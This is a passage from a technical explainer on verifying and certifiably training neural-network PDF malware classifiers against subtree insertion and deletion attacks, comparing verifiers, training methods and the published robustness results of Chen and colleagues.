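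Chen and colleagues combined the two ideas. They propagate expressions through the network and use two linear equations to bound each uncertain ReLU.

### Safe boxes that the method cannot prove

Take a single neuron whose input z ranges over [−1, 1], and let the score be

s = ReLU(z) + 0.25

A ReLU is never negative, so s is at least 0.25 and the box is safe. But the lower line for this range is z/2, which falls to −0.5 when z = −1. The computed lower bound on s is then −0.5 + 0.25 = −0.25, so the proof fails.

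Concretisation, though cruder, gives a tighter bound here. It gives the ReLU a lower bound of 0, so the score's lower bound is the correct 0.25. It also gives a tighter upper bound in the three-neuron example, where it finds the true maximum of 1 and the relaxation gives 1.375, but only the lower bound matters for a malicious verdict. A verifier could avoid the looser bounds by calculating each bound both ways and using the tighter result.

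More surprisingly, a larger box can be easier to prove safe than a smaller box inside it. Let

s = ReLU(z) − 0.6z + 0.05

The lowest value of this score is 0.05, at z = 0. If z ranges over [−1, 1], the lower line is 0.5z. The score's lower expression is 0.5z − 0.6z + 0.05 = −0.1z + 0.05, which falls to −0.05 at z = 1, so the proof fails. If z ranges over [−1, 1.5], the slope of the lower line is 1.5/2.5 = 0.6. The lower expression becomes 0.6z − 0.6z + 0.05 = 0.05, so the proof succeeds.

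| Range of z | Lower line for the ReLU | Lower bound on s | True minimum of s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| [−1, 1] | 0.5z | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| [−1, 1.5] | 0.6z | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Enlarging the box changed the line's slope, and the new slope exactly cancelled the other term. Plain intervals are inclusion isotonic, so enlarging the input range can never tighten their bounds. Their lower bounds are −0.55 for the smaller range and −0.85 for the larger one, both looser than the symbolic bounds.

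The proof for the larger range is valid and also covers the smaller range, so a proof of property E also proves B. A table that reports each attempt separately can still show a higher VRA for E than for B, as some rows of Chen and colleagues' table do.

A different gap comes from the fractional vectors in a box. Suppose a network with one free feature x has the score

s = ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x) − 0.25

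The score is 0.25 at both x = 0 and x = 1, so the network detects every real file. At x = 0.5 the score is −0.25, so the network classifies that vector as benign, although no PDF can produce it. Because the continuous box contains this vector, no analysis of the box can prove it safe, however precise. To settle such a case, a verifier has to use the fact that the features are binary.

### Rounding

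The proofs above assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Wang and colleagues give the example of a neuron whose true range is [0.00000001, 0.00000002]. With seven decimal places, both ends round to 0. If the next layer multiplies the value by 1,000, the true range becomes [0.00001, 0.00002], but the computed range is still [0, 0]. The computed range excludes the true values, so the analysis is no longer sound.

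ReluVal handles rounding error with outward rounding, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. The ranges become slightly wider but still contain the true values. In a verifier without this precaution, rounding error is unlikely to change the sign of a computed lower bound of 0.25, but it might change the sign of one as small as 0.0000001.

### From boxes to files

A file counts towards VRA only if the verifier proves all of its boxes safe. For property B, this means that all 42 of the file's lower bounds must be positive.

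This way of counting is strict, and it should be, because an attacker who knows about one weak subtree can always choose it. Suppose a network resists insertion everywhere except under /Root/Pages, so that for each of the 3,416 test files the proof fails on one box and succeeds on the other 41. The verifier has then proved 140,056 of 143,472 boxes, or 97.6%, but the VRA for property B is zero.

A VRA of 99% means that at most about 34 of the 3,416 files have any unproved box. Even if the verifier failed on every box of those files, it would still have proved about 99% of all boxes, and if it failed on only one box in each of those files, it would have proved 99.98%.

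A proof has more chances to fail when a property has more boxes per file, but the number of boxes alone doesn't determine how hard the property is to prove. Property E has only one box per file, but that box allows every absent path to appear, which makes many more ReLUs uncertain and the bounds looser.

### Splitting an undecided box

If the lower bound for a box isn't positive, a verifier can cut the box into pieces and check each one. If it proves every piece safe, the whole box is safe. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes ReluVal as combining symbolic expressions for the bounds with a search that repeatedly refines the input intervals.

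ReluVal cuts the range of one feature in half. Narrower ranges leave fewer ReLUs uncertain, and Wang and colleagues prove that repeated cuts bring the computed output range arbitrarily close to the true one. To save work, ReluVal first cuts the feature with the most influence on the output. If the output can only rise, or only fall, as a feature increases, ReluVal checks only the two ends of that feature's range.

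Splitting input intervals suits networks with few inputs. Wang and colleagues mainly tested ReluVal on an aircraft collision-avoidance system with five inputs. With 1,190 free features, splitting each one once would produce 2^1190 pieces, as many as there are vectors to check.

Neurify instead splits the box at an uncertain neuron. One piece contains the vectors that give the neuron an input of at most 0, and the other contains the rest. The neuron's ReLU is linear in each piece, so it needs no relaxation. For s = ReLU(z) + 0.25, s is 0.25 in the first piece and z + 0.25 in the second, where z is above 0. Both pieces are safe, so the whole box is safe, which the relaxation could not prove.

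A PDF network has at most 400 neurons to split on, and many of them need no split in any given box because they are always active or always inactive there. Each split can still double the number of pieces, so Neurify starts with the neurons that most influence the output. A linear solver checks each piece. If it finds a possible counterexample, Neurify runs it through the actual network to see whether it is real.

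On a digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, the relaxation alone left 58 of 100 images undecided within the time limit at one medium perturbation size. Adding splitting reduced this to 12.

Wang and colleagues also tested Neurify on malware classifiers. One had two hidden layers of 200 neurons each, like the PDF networks, and classified Android apps using 545,334 features. The test was whether adding permissions to a malicious app could make it look benign. With an hour for each of 500 cases, Neurify decided 324 and ran out of time on the rest. The paper's summary table lists 297 of the decided cases as safe and 27 as violated, but a more detailed table swaps these totals. The summary table's version makes more sense, because safe cases then become rarer as the attacker's allowance grows. Neurify decided all 100 cases with the smallest allowance but only 26 of 100 with the largest.

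So in 2018, exact verification at this size worked for small boxes but mostly failed for larger ones. However, the researchers had not trained this network to be easy to verify.

### What current verifiers can do at this size

The best-known successor to these systems is alpha-beta-CROWN, which also combines linear bounds with splitting but runs on graphics processors and handles many pieces at once. It improves on Neurify's fixed lines by adjusting its bounds through gradient ascent, a step-by-step search for better values. Any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 lies on or below the ReLU, so a verifier can use any such line as a lower bound. For s = ReLU(z) + 0.25, a slope of 0 proves the box safe. For s = ReLU(z) − 0.6z + 0.05, a slope of 0.6 does.

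The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) still describes splitting as the remedy for linear bounds that are too loose. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) also trims each piece, using linear constraints to discard regions that the verifier has already proved safe or that don't matter to that piece. This can greatly reduce the number of pieces that remain.

The annual VNN-COMP competition compares such tools. For each network and box, a tool must prove the property or produce a counterexample within a time limit. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that alpha-beta-CROWN came first overall. Three of its results are relevant to the PDF networks, which have 400 ReLUs and about 744,000 weights and biases.

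| Benchmark | Networks | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 5 inputs, 300 ReLUs | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| MalBeWare (malware classification) | About 4,000 inputs, 102,000 to 1.5 million parameters | 131 | 19 | 0 |
| CORA (image classification) | 784 or 3,072 inputs, 7 layers of 250 ReLUs | 22 | 131 | 27 |

MalBeWare is the closest match in subject and size, and alpha-beta-CROWN decided all 150 cases. The competition limits each benchmark to six hours, so the average time limit per case was at most 144 seconds. In 2018, Neurify did not decide a third of its cases with a limit of one hour each, though the networks and hardware were different.

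The comparison is weakened because Kaulen and colleagues had not yet received a description of MalBeWare's properties, so its boxes may be much smaller than those for PDF edits. Box size matters because a small numerical change to a binary feature means nothing for the actual file, as Robinette, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2024) point out in *Case Study*, where they verified malware classifiers with at most 16 hidden neurons. The PDF boxes avoid that problem by letting a feature range from 0 to 1, but this also makes them wide, and wide boxes make ReLUs uncertain.

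The CORA results show that a network's size alone doesn't determine how hard it is to verify. The CORA networks have more than four times as many ReLUs as a PDF network, and the best tool left 15% of the cases undecided. Most of the cases it did decide had counterexamples, which are often much easier to find than proofs. A network with no resistance to insertion is therefore easy to decide, because a quick search will find a vector that evades it. A network trained for resistance can also be easy, because its bounds are tight, so the hard cases are the networks between these two extremes.

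For two layers of 200 neurons, exact verification is therefore practical for many boxes, though no tool is guaranteed to settle every one. It would be most useful for the files that a single pass of symbolic intervals leaves undecided, where it could either complete the proof or find a vector that evades the network. It could also exclude the fractional vectors. One VNN-COMP benchmark already adds neurons to its networks to reject inputs other than 0 and 1, and mixed-integer programming, which alpha-beta-CROWN uses for smaller networks, can in principle impose the same restriction directly.

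These tools are complicated programs, and a bug can make one report a proof that is wrong. Kaulen and colleagues list incorrect results or missing counterexamples for three of the seven tools under their strict rules, and for five when they allow a small numerical tolerance. Alpha-beta-CROWN is on neither list. The organisers hope eventually to require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

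Exact methods are also slow, which limits their use. At 144 seconds each, the 143,472 test boxes for property B would take up to 239 days on one machine. It makes sense to run the fast pass on every box first and split only those it leaves unproven. Training has to rely almost entirely on the fast pass, because the network's weights change after every batch of files and the bounds must then be recomputed.

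## Training a network on its worst-case loss

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. The usual loss for a classifier is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. In a PDF network this depends only on the score s. Softmax gives the malicious class a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−s)), so the losses are

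malicious file: ln(1 + e^(−s))

benign file: ln(1 + e^s)

A malicious file has a loss of 0.05 at a score of 3, 0.69 at a score of 0, and 3.05 at a score of −3.

Ordinary training minimises the sum of these losses over the training files. Edited versions of the files don't enter the sum, so nothing stops the network from relying on features that an attacker can easily change. Robust optimisation replaces each file's loss with the largest loss anywhere in the allowed region:

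minimise over the weights: the sum, over all files, of the largest loss in the file's box

In *MixTrain*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2018) call the two halves of this problem the outer minimisation and the inner maximisation. Gradient descent handles the outer minimisation just as it handles ordinary training. The inner maximisation is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. Training therefore has to use an estimate of the largest loss, which can be too high or too low.

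### Underestimates and overestimates

Adversarial training runs an attack on each file and trains the network on the worst input that the attack finds. Verifiable training computes a sound lower bound on the score over the whole box, here with symbolic intervals, and calculates the loss from that bound. A malicious file's loss rises as its score falls, so

loss at the attack's input ≤ true largest loss ≤ loss at the lower bound on the score

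The three-neuron network from the previous section shows how far apart these numbers can be. The malicious file's score stays at 1 when the attacker adds either page path alone, but falls to 0.25 when the attacker adds both. An attack that adds one path at a time and keeps a change only if the score falls will therefore keep neither path, and the score will stay at 1.

| Method | Lowest score | Loss |
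| --- | --- | --- |
| One-path-at-a-time attack | 1 | 0.31 |
| Checking every vector | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Symbolic intervals | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Plain intervals | −1.75 | 1.91 |

Underestimating the worst-case loss is the more dangerous error, because training can reduce the loss on the inputs that one attack finds and leave worse inputs elsewhere in the box. Wang and colleagues demonstrated this on handwritten-digit classifiers that had been adversarially trained with projected gradient descent, an attack that repeatedly takes small steps in the direction that raises the loss. That attack still succeeded on 39.2% of the images for one network. A new attack, which used the slopes of symbolic interval bounds to choose better starting points, succeeded on 56.2% in the same amount of time.

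Using the stronger attack in training didn't solve the problem. On a small digit network, training with it still converged poorly after 12 hours.

An overestimate of the worst-case loss can still be used to prove robustness. If the computed loss for a malicious box is below ln 2 (about 0.69), the lower bound on the score is positive, and the network provably detects everything in the box. On another digit network, adversarial training reached an ERA of 96.0% but a VRA of zero, while Wang and colleagues' verifiable training reached an ERA of 96.3% and a VRA of 91.6%.

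The disadvantage of an overestimate is that training may work hard to remove a weakness that doesn't exist.

### The combined loss

Chen and colleagues train on the sum of two losses, with equal weights:

loss = ordinary loss on the file + worst-case loss over its box

In practice, the upper bound from symbolic intervals replaces the second term. The first term is included because earlier work had found that training for robustness alone reduces ordinary accuracy.

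The first term, the ordinary loss, is partly redundant for malicious files, because each box contains the original file and the worst-case loss is therefore never smaller than the ordinary loss. Benign files have no boxes in this scheme, so only the ordinary loss includes them. Without it, a network could reach almost zero loss by classifying every PDF as malicious.

There are good reasons to require the properties only of malicious files. An attacker gains by making malware look benign, while someone who writes an honest document has no reason to make it look malicious. Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, ignored the second case for the same reason in their work on Android apps. An insertion property for benign files could also be wrong, because it would require the network to classify a benign document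 as benign even after someone had inserted an exploit into it.

### One training step

Suppose the next batch contains a malicious PDF and its property B box for /Root/Pages. The training program does the following.

1. It represents the box as two feature vectors. The lower one is the file's own vector. The upper one is the same except that all 1,195 features under /Root/Pages are 1. The features of each subtree sit next to each other in the vector, so the program only has to overwrite one continuous stretch.
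2. It carries symbolic intervals through the network, using the current weights, and gets a lower bound on the score.
3. It puts that bound into the formula for a malicious file's loss.
4. It does the same for the other boxes in the batch and combines their losses.
5. It works backwards through the whole calculation to find how a small change in each weight would change the combined loss. This is backpropagation, the same procedure as in ordinary training. It works here because the bound is itself a formula in the weights.
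6. It changes the weights to reduce the loss. The PDF networks use Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight.

The three-neuron network can illustrate such a step with one weight. Its score is h1 − h2 − c·h3, where c is currently 0.75 and the other weights are held fixed. The lower bound on the malicious file's score is 1 − c, so the worst-case loss is ln(1 + e^(c − 1)). At c = 0.75 this loss rises by 0.44 per unit of c, so training on it will lower c. The file's ordinary loss doesn't depend on c, because h3 is 0 until somebody adds both page paths, so ordinary training on this file would leave the weakness in place.

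Adding a benign document that has both page paths and no script makes c fall more slowly. The document's score is −c and its loss is ln(1 + e^(−c)), which falls by 0.32 per unit of c, so this file alone would raise c. The two slopes add up to 0.12, and plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 lowers c from 0.750 to 0.738.

Further steps bring c towards 0.5, where the two pushes cancel. The malicious file's lower bound is then 0.5 and the benign document's score is −0.5, so both verdicts are right. Training has made the malicious box safer but has also moved the benign document closer to a false alarm.

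### Alternating batches

A network that must satisfy several properties needs several worst-case losses. Chen and colleagues train on a different kind of mini-batch for each loss, where a mini-batch is the small group of examples used for one weight update. For Robust A+B, some updates reduce the ordinary loss on files, some reduce the worst-case loss on insertion boxes, and others reduce the worst-case loss on deletion boxes. The program mixes these batches at random. The combined loss is therefore a sum over an epoch, or one pass through the training data, and a single update may involve only one part of it.

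The idea of mixing the two aims comes partly from *MixTrain*, which shares three of its four authors with the PDF paper. When Wang and colleagues trained an image classifier for robustness and then continued with ordinary training, the ordinary loss fell and the worst-case loss rose. Training in the opposite order reversed the effect. The later stage undid some of the earlier one, which is a reason to train for both aims together.

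Their own method was different from alternating batches, however. It had two parts:

- It computed bounds for only a random sample of the training images. With 1,000 images out of 50,000, the cost of the bounds fell to 2% of the original.
- It adjusted the balance between the two losses after each epoch. If accuracy was above a target, the weight on the worst-case loss rose by 0.05, and otherwise it fell by 0.05.

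On one image network, replacing a fixed equal weighting with an adjustable one raised VRA from 30.9% to 37.6% and accuracy from 71.4% to 71.7%. Chen and colleagues used the fixed equal weighting for PDFs.

### Set-up and training time

The training set had 13,192 PDFs, 6,896 malicious and 6,296 benign. Every neural network in the study, whether ordinary or verifiably trained, had two hidden layers of 200 ReLUs and trained for 20 epochs in batches of 50, using the Adam optimizer with a learning rate of 0.01. Training ran on a desktop computer with one graphics card.

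The ordinary network trained in less than a minute, Robust A in 11 minutes and Robust A+B in 84. Most of the difference comes from the number of boxes. Chen and colleagues report an average of 0.036 seconds per batch, so each network's training time can be estimated by assuming that every epoch goes once through all the files and boxes.

| Network | Training boxes | Batches per epoch, including 264 ordinary ones | Estimated minutes | Reported minutes |
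| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robust E | 6,867 | 402 | 5 | 6 |
| Robust A | 30,655 | 878 | 11 | 11 |
| Robust C | 62,445 | 1,513 | 18 | 25 |
| Robust B | 288,414 | 6,033 | 72 | 102 |
| Robust D | 288,414 | 6,033 | 72 | 104 |
| Robust A+B | 319,069 | 6,647 | 80 | 84 |
| Robust A+B+E | 325,936 | 6,785 | 81 | 84 |

The estimates are roughly right, which suggests training went through every box. They don't explain why Robust B took longer than Robust A+B, which has more boxes.

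Adversarial retraining was faster, taking 7 minutes for properties A and B together, because it used whole-subtree insertions and deletions to make its adversarial examples and didn't need to compute bounds.

The batch counts also cast doubt on whether the weighting was equal in practice. In each epoch, Robust A+B has 5,769 batches of insertion boxes, 614 of deletion boxes and 264 of ordinary files. Unless the ordinary batches repeat, which the paper doesn't specify, training makes about 22 insertion updates for every update that includes a benign file, and benign files make up only 2% of the examples in an epoch. This may have biased the network towards classifying files as malicious, but nobody seems to have tested it.

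### Why the properties cover small distances

The benign document in the example above was outside the malicious file's box, so the network could classify both correctly. Suppose instead that the benign document has a script as well as both page paths. It is then inside the box, at the vector where the malicious file's score is lowest. The malicious file's loss pushes the score at that vector up, and the benign document's loss pushes it down by the same formula. Their sum is smallest at a score of 0, which favors neither class.

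When the worst points of malicious boxes coincide with benign files in unequal numbers, minimizing the total loss favors the label of the larger group. If one vector is the worst point of ten malicious boxes and the position of one benign file, the total loss is smallest at a score of ln 10, or about 2.3. At that score, the network classifies the benign file as malicious.

Even without an exact collision like this, a vector in a malicious box can lie very close to the vectors of benign files. The network then has to change its verdict over a small difference in features, and it can easily misclassify new benign files as malicious.

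Larger regions make both problems more likely. Attackers often imitate benign documents, so a region that covers most of what an attacker could do will contain many vectors that look benign. Chen and colleagues give this as their reason for limiting the subtree distance, since false alarms are such a serious problem when most files are benign. They concentrate on distance one and train the networks for D and E partly to compare them with monotonic classifiers. False positive rates were higher for larger distances of the same type, which is consistent with this reasoning.

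### Two figures from earlier retraining

Chen and colleagues support their caution by citing earlier adversarial retraining, which they say raised the false positive rate to as much as 85% for PDFs and to 67% for Android apps. The 85% figure needs a qualification, and the 67% figure is a mistake.

The 85% figure comes from a slide in a talk by Evans (2017), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, on joint work with Xu and Qi. They used their automated search to evade the 2016 version of Hidost, a random forest, and then retrained the classifier. The slide gives false positive rates for the original and two retrained versions.

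| Classifier | Files labelled "Genome" | Benign files from Contagio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original Hidost | 0% | 0% |
| First retrained version | 78% | 30% |
| Second retrained version | 85% | 53% |

The false positive rate on benign files from Contagio, the collection that Chen and colleagues name, was 53%. The slide doesn't define "Genome". In work on this attack, the word usually refers to benign PDFs whose parts the search inserts into malware, so the column probably covers files of that kind, which would explain its higher rate. Retraining labels the evasive files malicious, and these files contain a lot of benign material, so the classifier learns to treat that material as a sign of malware. A rate of 53% is still useless in practice, and the result supports the argument for limiting the region.

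The 67% in Grosse and colleagues is the share of malware that evaded detection under attack, not a false positive rate on benign apps. They trained neural networks on DREBIN, a collection of about 129,000 Android apps, and attacked them by adding up to 20 entries to an app's manifest, the file that lists its components and permissions. Of the malicious apps that one network had previously caught, 73% evaded detection after these additions. They then trained the network further on 100 of the evasive apps, and the attack's success rate fell to 67%. For the retrained networks, the paper reports evasion rates, missed malware and the number of changes the attack needed, but no false positive rates.

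The Android result is therefore evidence that light retraining helps little, but it gives no information about false alarms. Using more evasive apps didn't reliably help either. With 250 of them, the attack's success rate on the same network rose to 79%.

Adversarial retraining does not always produce many false alarms. Chen and colleagues' retrained networks had false alarm rates at or below 0.15%, even the one trained on insertions into 41 subtrees. Its adversarial examples had every feature in those subtrees set to 1, and no real document looks like that. The false alarm rate seems to depend on how closely the adversarial examples resemble benign files, and that resemblance also makes them useful to an attacker.

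### Loose bounds, tight bounds and later research

Researchers now usually call verifiable training "certified training", and most of them study image classifiers. Symbolic intervals prove much more than plain intervals about a given network, but Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, report that training methods based on plain intervals currently give the best results. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) likewise describes plain intervals as the core of all recent leading methods.

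*Position* (2025) notes that linear relaxations, the family that includes symbolic intervals, typically give tighter bounds. But tighter bounds don't necessarily lead to better certified training, as *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) points out in its review of earlier work. A network's weights adapt to whichever bound it trains on, so a bound that is very loose for an ordinary network can become fairly tight for one trained on it.

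In 2018, Wang and colleagues trained a small digit-recognition network for 12 hours with each of several methods. Their own method, which used symbolic bounds, reached a VRA of 97.1%, while a rival method that used plain boxes reached 60.6%. Later researchers got much better results from plain boxes by changing the training procedure, for example by enlarging the box gradually and choosing the initial weights more carefully.

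Loose bounds still have a drawback, which researchers call over-regularisation. In the three-neuron network, the effects of the page paths on h1 and h2 cancel exactly, so the weights that produce them do no harm. Plain intervals don't account for this cancellation, so training on them would shrink some of these weights anyway, and a larger network might need such weights to classify ordinary files.

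Newer methods reduce this problem by accepting a training loss that isn't a sound bound. SABR uses an attack to find a bad input and computes intervals only for a small box around it. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the attack's loss and the interval loss. In the example, the attack gives 0.31 and plain intervals give 1.91, so a weight of about one-sixth on the interval loss would produce the true worst-case loss of 0.58. The final guarantee is unaffected because a separate verifier checks the finished network with sound bounds.

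Kaulen and colleagues write that certified training still produces image classifiers that are generally far less accurate on unmodified data than ordinary networks. They also argue that comparing methods at a single setting is misleading, since every method can trade some accuracy for more provable robustness. They therefore ran an automated search over learning rates, loss weights, training schedules and other settings, looking for those where neither accuracy nor provable robustness could improve without the other getting worse. Many methods did better than originally reported, and recent progress was smaller than it had seemed. SABR was generally best when accuracy on unmodified data mattered most, and MTL-IBP was generally best when provable robustness did.

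By these standards, the PDF networks had very little tuning. They used one fixed weighting, settings taken from the ordinary network, and only 20 epochs. The first successful method with plain intervals took hundreds of epochs just to enlarge its boxes. The published results for each PDF network therefore cover only one weighting. Nobody has measured the others, and one of them might give fewer false alarms for the same VRA.

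A modern version could train on plain intervals or an MTL-IBP loss, gradually raise the upper limits of the absent features from 0 to 1, and use a verifier such as alpha-beta-CROWN for the final proofs. The gain is hard to predict because the image studies mostly concern small changes to every pixel, whereas in a PDF box hundreds of features vary over their whole range and the others stay fixed. Malicious and benign PDFs in Contagio are also much easier to tell apart than most images, so the PDF networks had less accuracy to lose from robust training.

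## What was proved, and how the alternatives compared

Chen and colleagues used verifiably robust training for seven networks and compared them with twelve baseline models. They measured VRA by running symbolic interval analysis over the boxes of the 3,416 malicious test files they could parse. The table gives VRA in per cent for nine of the 19 models.

| Model | A: delete in 1 | B: insert in 1 | C: delete in 2 | D: insert in 41 | E: insert in 42 |
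| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary network | 90.25 | 0 | 49.82 | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarially retrained A+B | 98.51 | 0 | 87.47 | 0 | 0 |
| Ensemble A+B | 97.22 | 99.97 | 7.43 | 0 | 0 |
| Monotonic, 100 trees | 7.67 | 99.04 | 0 | 99.04 | 99.04 |
| Robust A | 99.77 | 0 | 89.43 | 0 | 0 |
| Robust B | 46.43 | 99.77 | 1.26 | 0 | 0 |
| Robust A+B | 99.68 | 91.86 | 85.28 | 0 | 0 |
| Robust D | 18.00 | 92.21 | 9.84 | 99.91 | 99.91 |
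| Robust A+B+E | 99.03 | 99.00 | 58.58 | 88.96 | 88.99 |

Robust A+B, which the researchers call their best model, provably resists every deletion in one subtree for all but 11 of the files, and every insertion in one subtree for 3,138 files (91.86%). It has no resistance to insertion in 41 or 42 subtrees.

The paper's abstract gives an average VRA of 92.27% over three properties. These are A, B and C, since (99.68 + 91.86 + 85.28) / 3 = 92.27. Including C is reasonable, because the robustly trained network did far better on it than the ordinary network, even though the training didn't target it. But the average leaves out the other two properties, on which its VRA was zero. The average over all five would be 55.36%.

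An average over properties is also hard to interpret, because an attacker needs only one weak point. The share of files for which both A and B are proved is more useful. For Robust A+B, the proof of A fails on 0.32% of files and the proof of B on 8.14%, so both succeed on about 91.5% to 91.9% of files, depending on how much the failures overlap. For Robust A+B+E, a proof of C also proves A, and a proof of E also proves B and D, so all five properties are proved for between 47.6% and 58.6% of files.

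### How much the proofs miss

To tell whether failed proofs were due to weak networks or loose bounds, the researchers also attacked the networks with edits that each property allows. For property B, the attack picks a subtree and computes which absent feature would raise the benign score fastest. It sets that feature to 1 and repeats until the file evades detection or every feature in the subtree is 1. The attack succeeds on a file if it works for any subtree. It changes feature vectors, and the changed vectors may not correspond to working PDFs.

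Each cell below gives the range from the VRA to the ERA under this attack, in per cent.

| Model | A | B | C | D | E |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary network | 90.25–98.51 | 0 | 49.82–88.44 | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarially retrained A+B | 98.51–99.8 | 0–84.6 | 87.47–91.42 | 0–87.3 | 0–94.7 |
| Robust A+B | 99.68–99.77 | 91.86–99.97 | 85.28–91.04 | 0 | 0 |
| Robust A+B+E | 99.03–99.56 | 99.00–99.91 | 58.58–90.66 | 88.96–99.21 | 88.99–99.21 |

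The zeros for Robust A+B under D and E reflect real weaknesses, because the attack found an evading vector for every file. Under B, Robust A+B scored 91.86%, but the attack succeeded on only one file. That leaves 277 files undecided, so Robust A+B may be almost as resistant to single-subtree insertion as Robust B. An exact verifier could probably settle many of these cases.

The adversarially retrained network has the widest ranges. Retraining worked nearly as well as verifiable training against deletion in one subtree, but it fell short against insertion. The attack evaded the retrained network on 15.4% of files under B. The proof method succeeded on none of the other 84.6%, so nobody knows how many of those a better attack would get past the network.

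The ERA figures are direct evidence that a better attack exists. They rise from 84.6% for B to 87.3% for D and 94.7% for E, although the attacker has more freedom each time and could reuse the edits that worked under B. The true robust accuracy therefore can't exceed 84.6% for any of the three. Chen and colleagues point out the rise and attribute it to the attack choosing features greedily, one at a time. Testing only D and E would make this network look safer than it is.

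### Entries that contradict each other

Robust D has a VRA of 99.91% for E but only 92.21% for B. Since a proof of E also covers B, the 3,413 files with a proof of E also satisfy B, but the VRA for B leaves out at least 263 of them. The bounded attack on B gives an ERA of 99.94%, so the true robust accuracy for B is between 99.91% and 99.94%.

The same correction raises the B figure for Robust E, a network missing from the table above, from 91.86% to at least 99.21%. It also adds one file to the D figure for Robust A+B+E, which should be at least 88.99%.

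A plausible cause is the linear relaxation from Wang and colleagues. Its slopes depend on the box, so it can prove a large box safe but fail on a smaller one inside it. A D box and an E box differ in only one subtree, so their slopes are similar, but a B box lets the features of only one subtree vary, so its slopes can be quite different. Training on D boxes may have adjusted the weights so that the relaxation's errors cancel for the slopes that large boxes produce, but not for other slopes.

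This is an inference, and nobody has published a test of it. The number of boxes can't be the whole explanation, because D also needs 42 proofs per file and Robust D has 99.91% there. Robust A+B+E fits the inference, since it trained on B boxes as well as E boxes and reaches 99.00% for B. Robust A+B fits less well, since it also trained on B boxes but has only 91.86% for B, exactly the same as Robust E (3,138 files in both cases). Perhaps the bounds fail on the same batch of structurally identical files in both networks, but the published results don't list individual files.

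The VRA figures also confirm that the paper's other count of malicious test files, 3,461, is a mistake, because no whole number of files out of 3,461 rounds to 91.86%. The conclusion also mistakenly reports a VRA of "99.68% and 85.28%" for insertion and deletion. Both figures are for deletion, the first in one subtree and the second in two. The insertion figure is 91.86%, and the slides for the conference talk by Chen and colleagues label it correctly.

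### Why resisting insertion weakens resistance to deletion

The ordinary network is provably robust to deletion in one subtree for 90.25% of files. That figure falls to 46.43% for Robust B, which was trained only on insertion, and to 18.00% for Robust D, which was trained on much larger insertions. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to a general conflict between training tasks, but the way a classifier can recognise malware suggests a more specific reason.

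A malicious file might have scripts at both /Root/OpenAction/JS and /Root/Names/JavaScript but lack /Root/Metadata and /Root/StructTreeRoot, two subtrees common in benign PDFs. Four simple rules would all detect this file, but they withstand different edits.

| Call the file malicious if | A | B | C | D | E | Most similar model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| /Metadata is missing | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Ordinary network |
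| /OpenAction/JS is present | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Monotonic |
| At least two hold: /OpenAction/JS is present, /Metadata is missing, /StructTreeRoot is missing | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Robust A+B |
| /OpenAction/JS or /Names/JavaScript is present | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Robust A+B+E |

If a rule flags a PDF as malicious because benign content is missing, an attacker can't evade it by deleting more, but can evade it with a single insertion. Training against insertion therefore pushes a network towards rules that rely on the presence of content such as a script. Those rules withstand insertion, but an attacker can evade them by deleting that content.

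The other two rules withstand any edit in a single subtree because each has more evidence than it needs. The majority rule loses at most one of its three signs to such an edit. It fails once the attacker can insert in two subtrees, which is how Robust A+B can do well on A, B and C but score zero on D and E. The last rule ignores missing content and needs only one of two scripts, so it fails when the attacker deletes both. Robust A+B+E is likewise weakest on C. The last rule would also flag many benign documents that contain a script.

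The real networks weigh thousands of paths, so the match is only approximate, but it explains why one network can satisfy both A and B. The two properties conflict much less when the evidence is spread over several subtrees than when the network relies on a single piece of evidence.

### Voting ensembles

The two ensembles get their resistance from a voting procedure wrapped around an ordinary network, called the base learner.

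Ensemble A+B deletes one subtree from the file, runs the base learner on the rest, and repeats this for each subtree. It classifies the file as malicious if the base learner labels any of these reduced files malicious. If an attacker pastes benign pages into /Root/Pages, deleting that subtree leaves the same input as deleting it from the original file. If the base learner labels that input malicious, the ensemble classifies the file as malicious whatever pages the attacker added.

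Chen and colleagues therefore set the VRA for B equal to the share of malicious test files that the ensemble detects, 99.97%. However, the guarantee is certain only if the base learner flags every reduced file, not just one, which is enough for detection. To withstand insertion into /OpenAction, the ensemble generally depends on the reduced file without /OpenAction, and in the four-object example that file has no script left. The correction is probably small. The bounded attack on the base learner, which deletes features in each subtree until none remain, failed on 99.5% of files, so the guarantee should hold for about that many.

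On properties A and B alone, the ensemble has better proofs than Robust A+B, and it trained in 2 minutes instead of 84. It does badly on C because the attacker deletes from two subtrees and the ensemble then removes a third. A typical malicious file has only four or five subtrees, so the base learner has little left to use. Against property D, the ensemble removes one subtree, which leaves at least 40 that the attacker may have filled.

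Ensemble D passes the base learner one subtree at a time and calls the file malicious if any subtree looks malicious. An attacker who must leave one subtree untouched can still evade this check by choosing a harmless one, such as /Type, and hiding the script among benign material elsewhere in the file.

Its VRA is zero for all five properties, although the zeros for deletion partly reflect how the researchers checked it. For each subtree, they tested whether the base learner classifies every input between the original features and all zeros as malicious. This proof can succeed only if the base learner classifies an empty document as malicious. Under property A, the attacker can empty only one subtree, and a second suspicious subtree would still lead to detection, but the check does not account for this.

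### Monotonic classifiers

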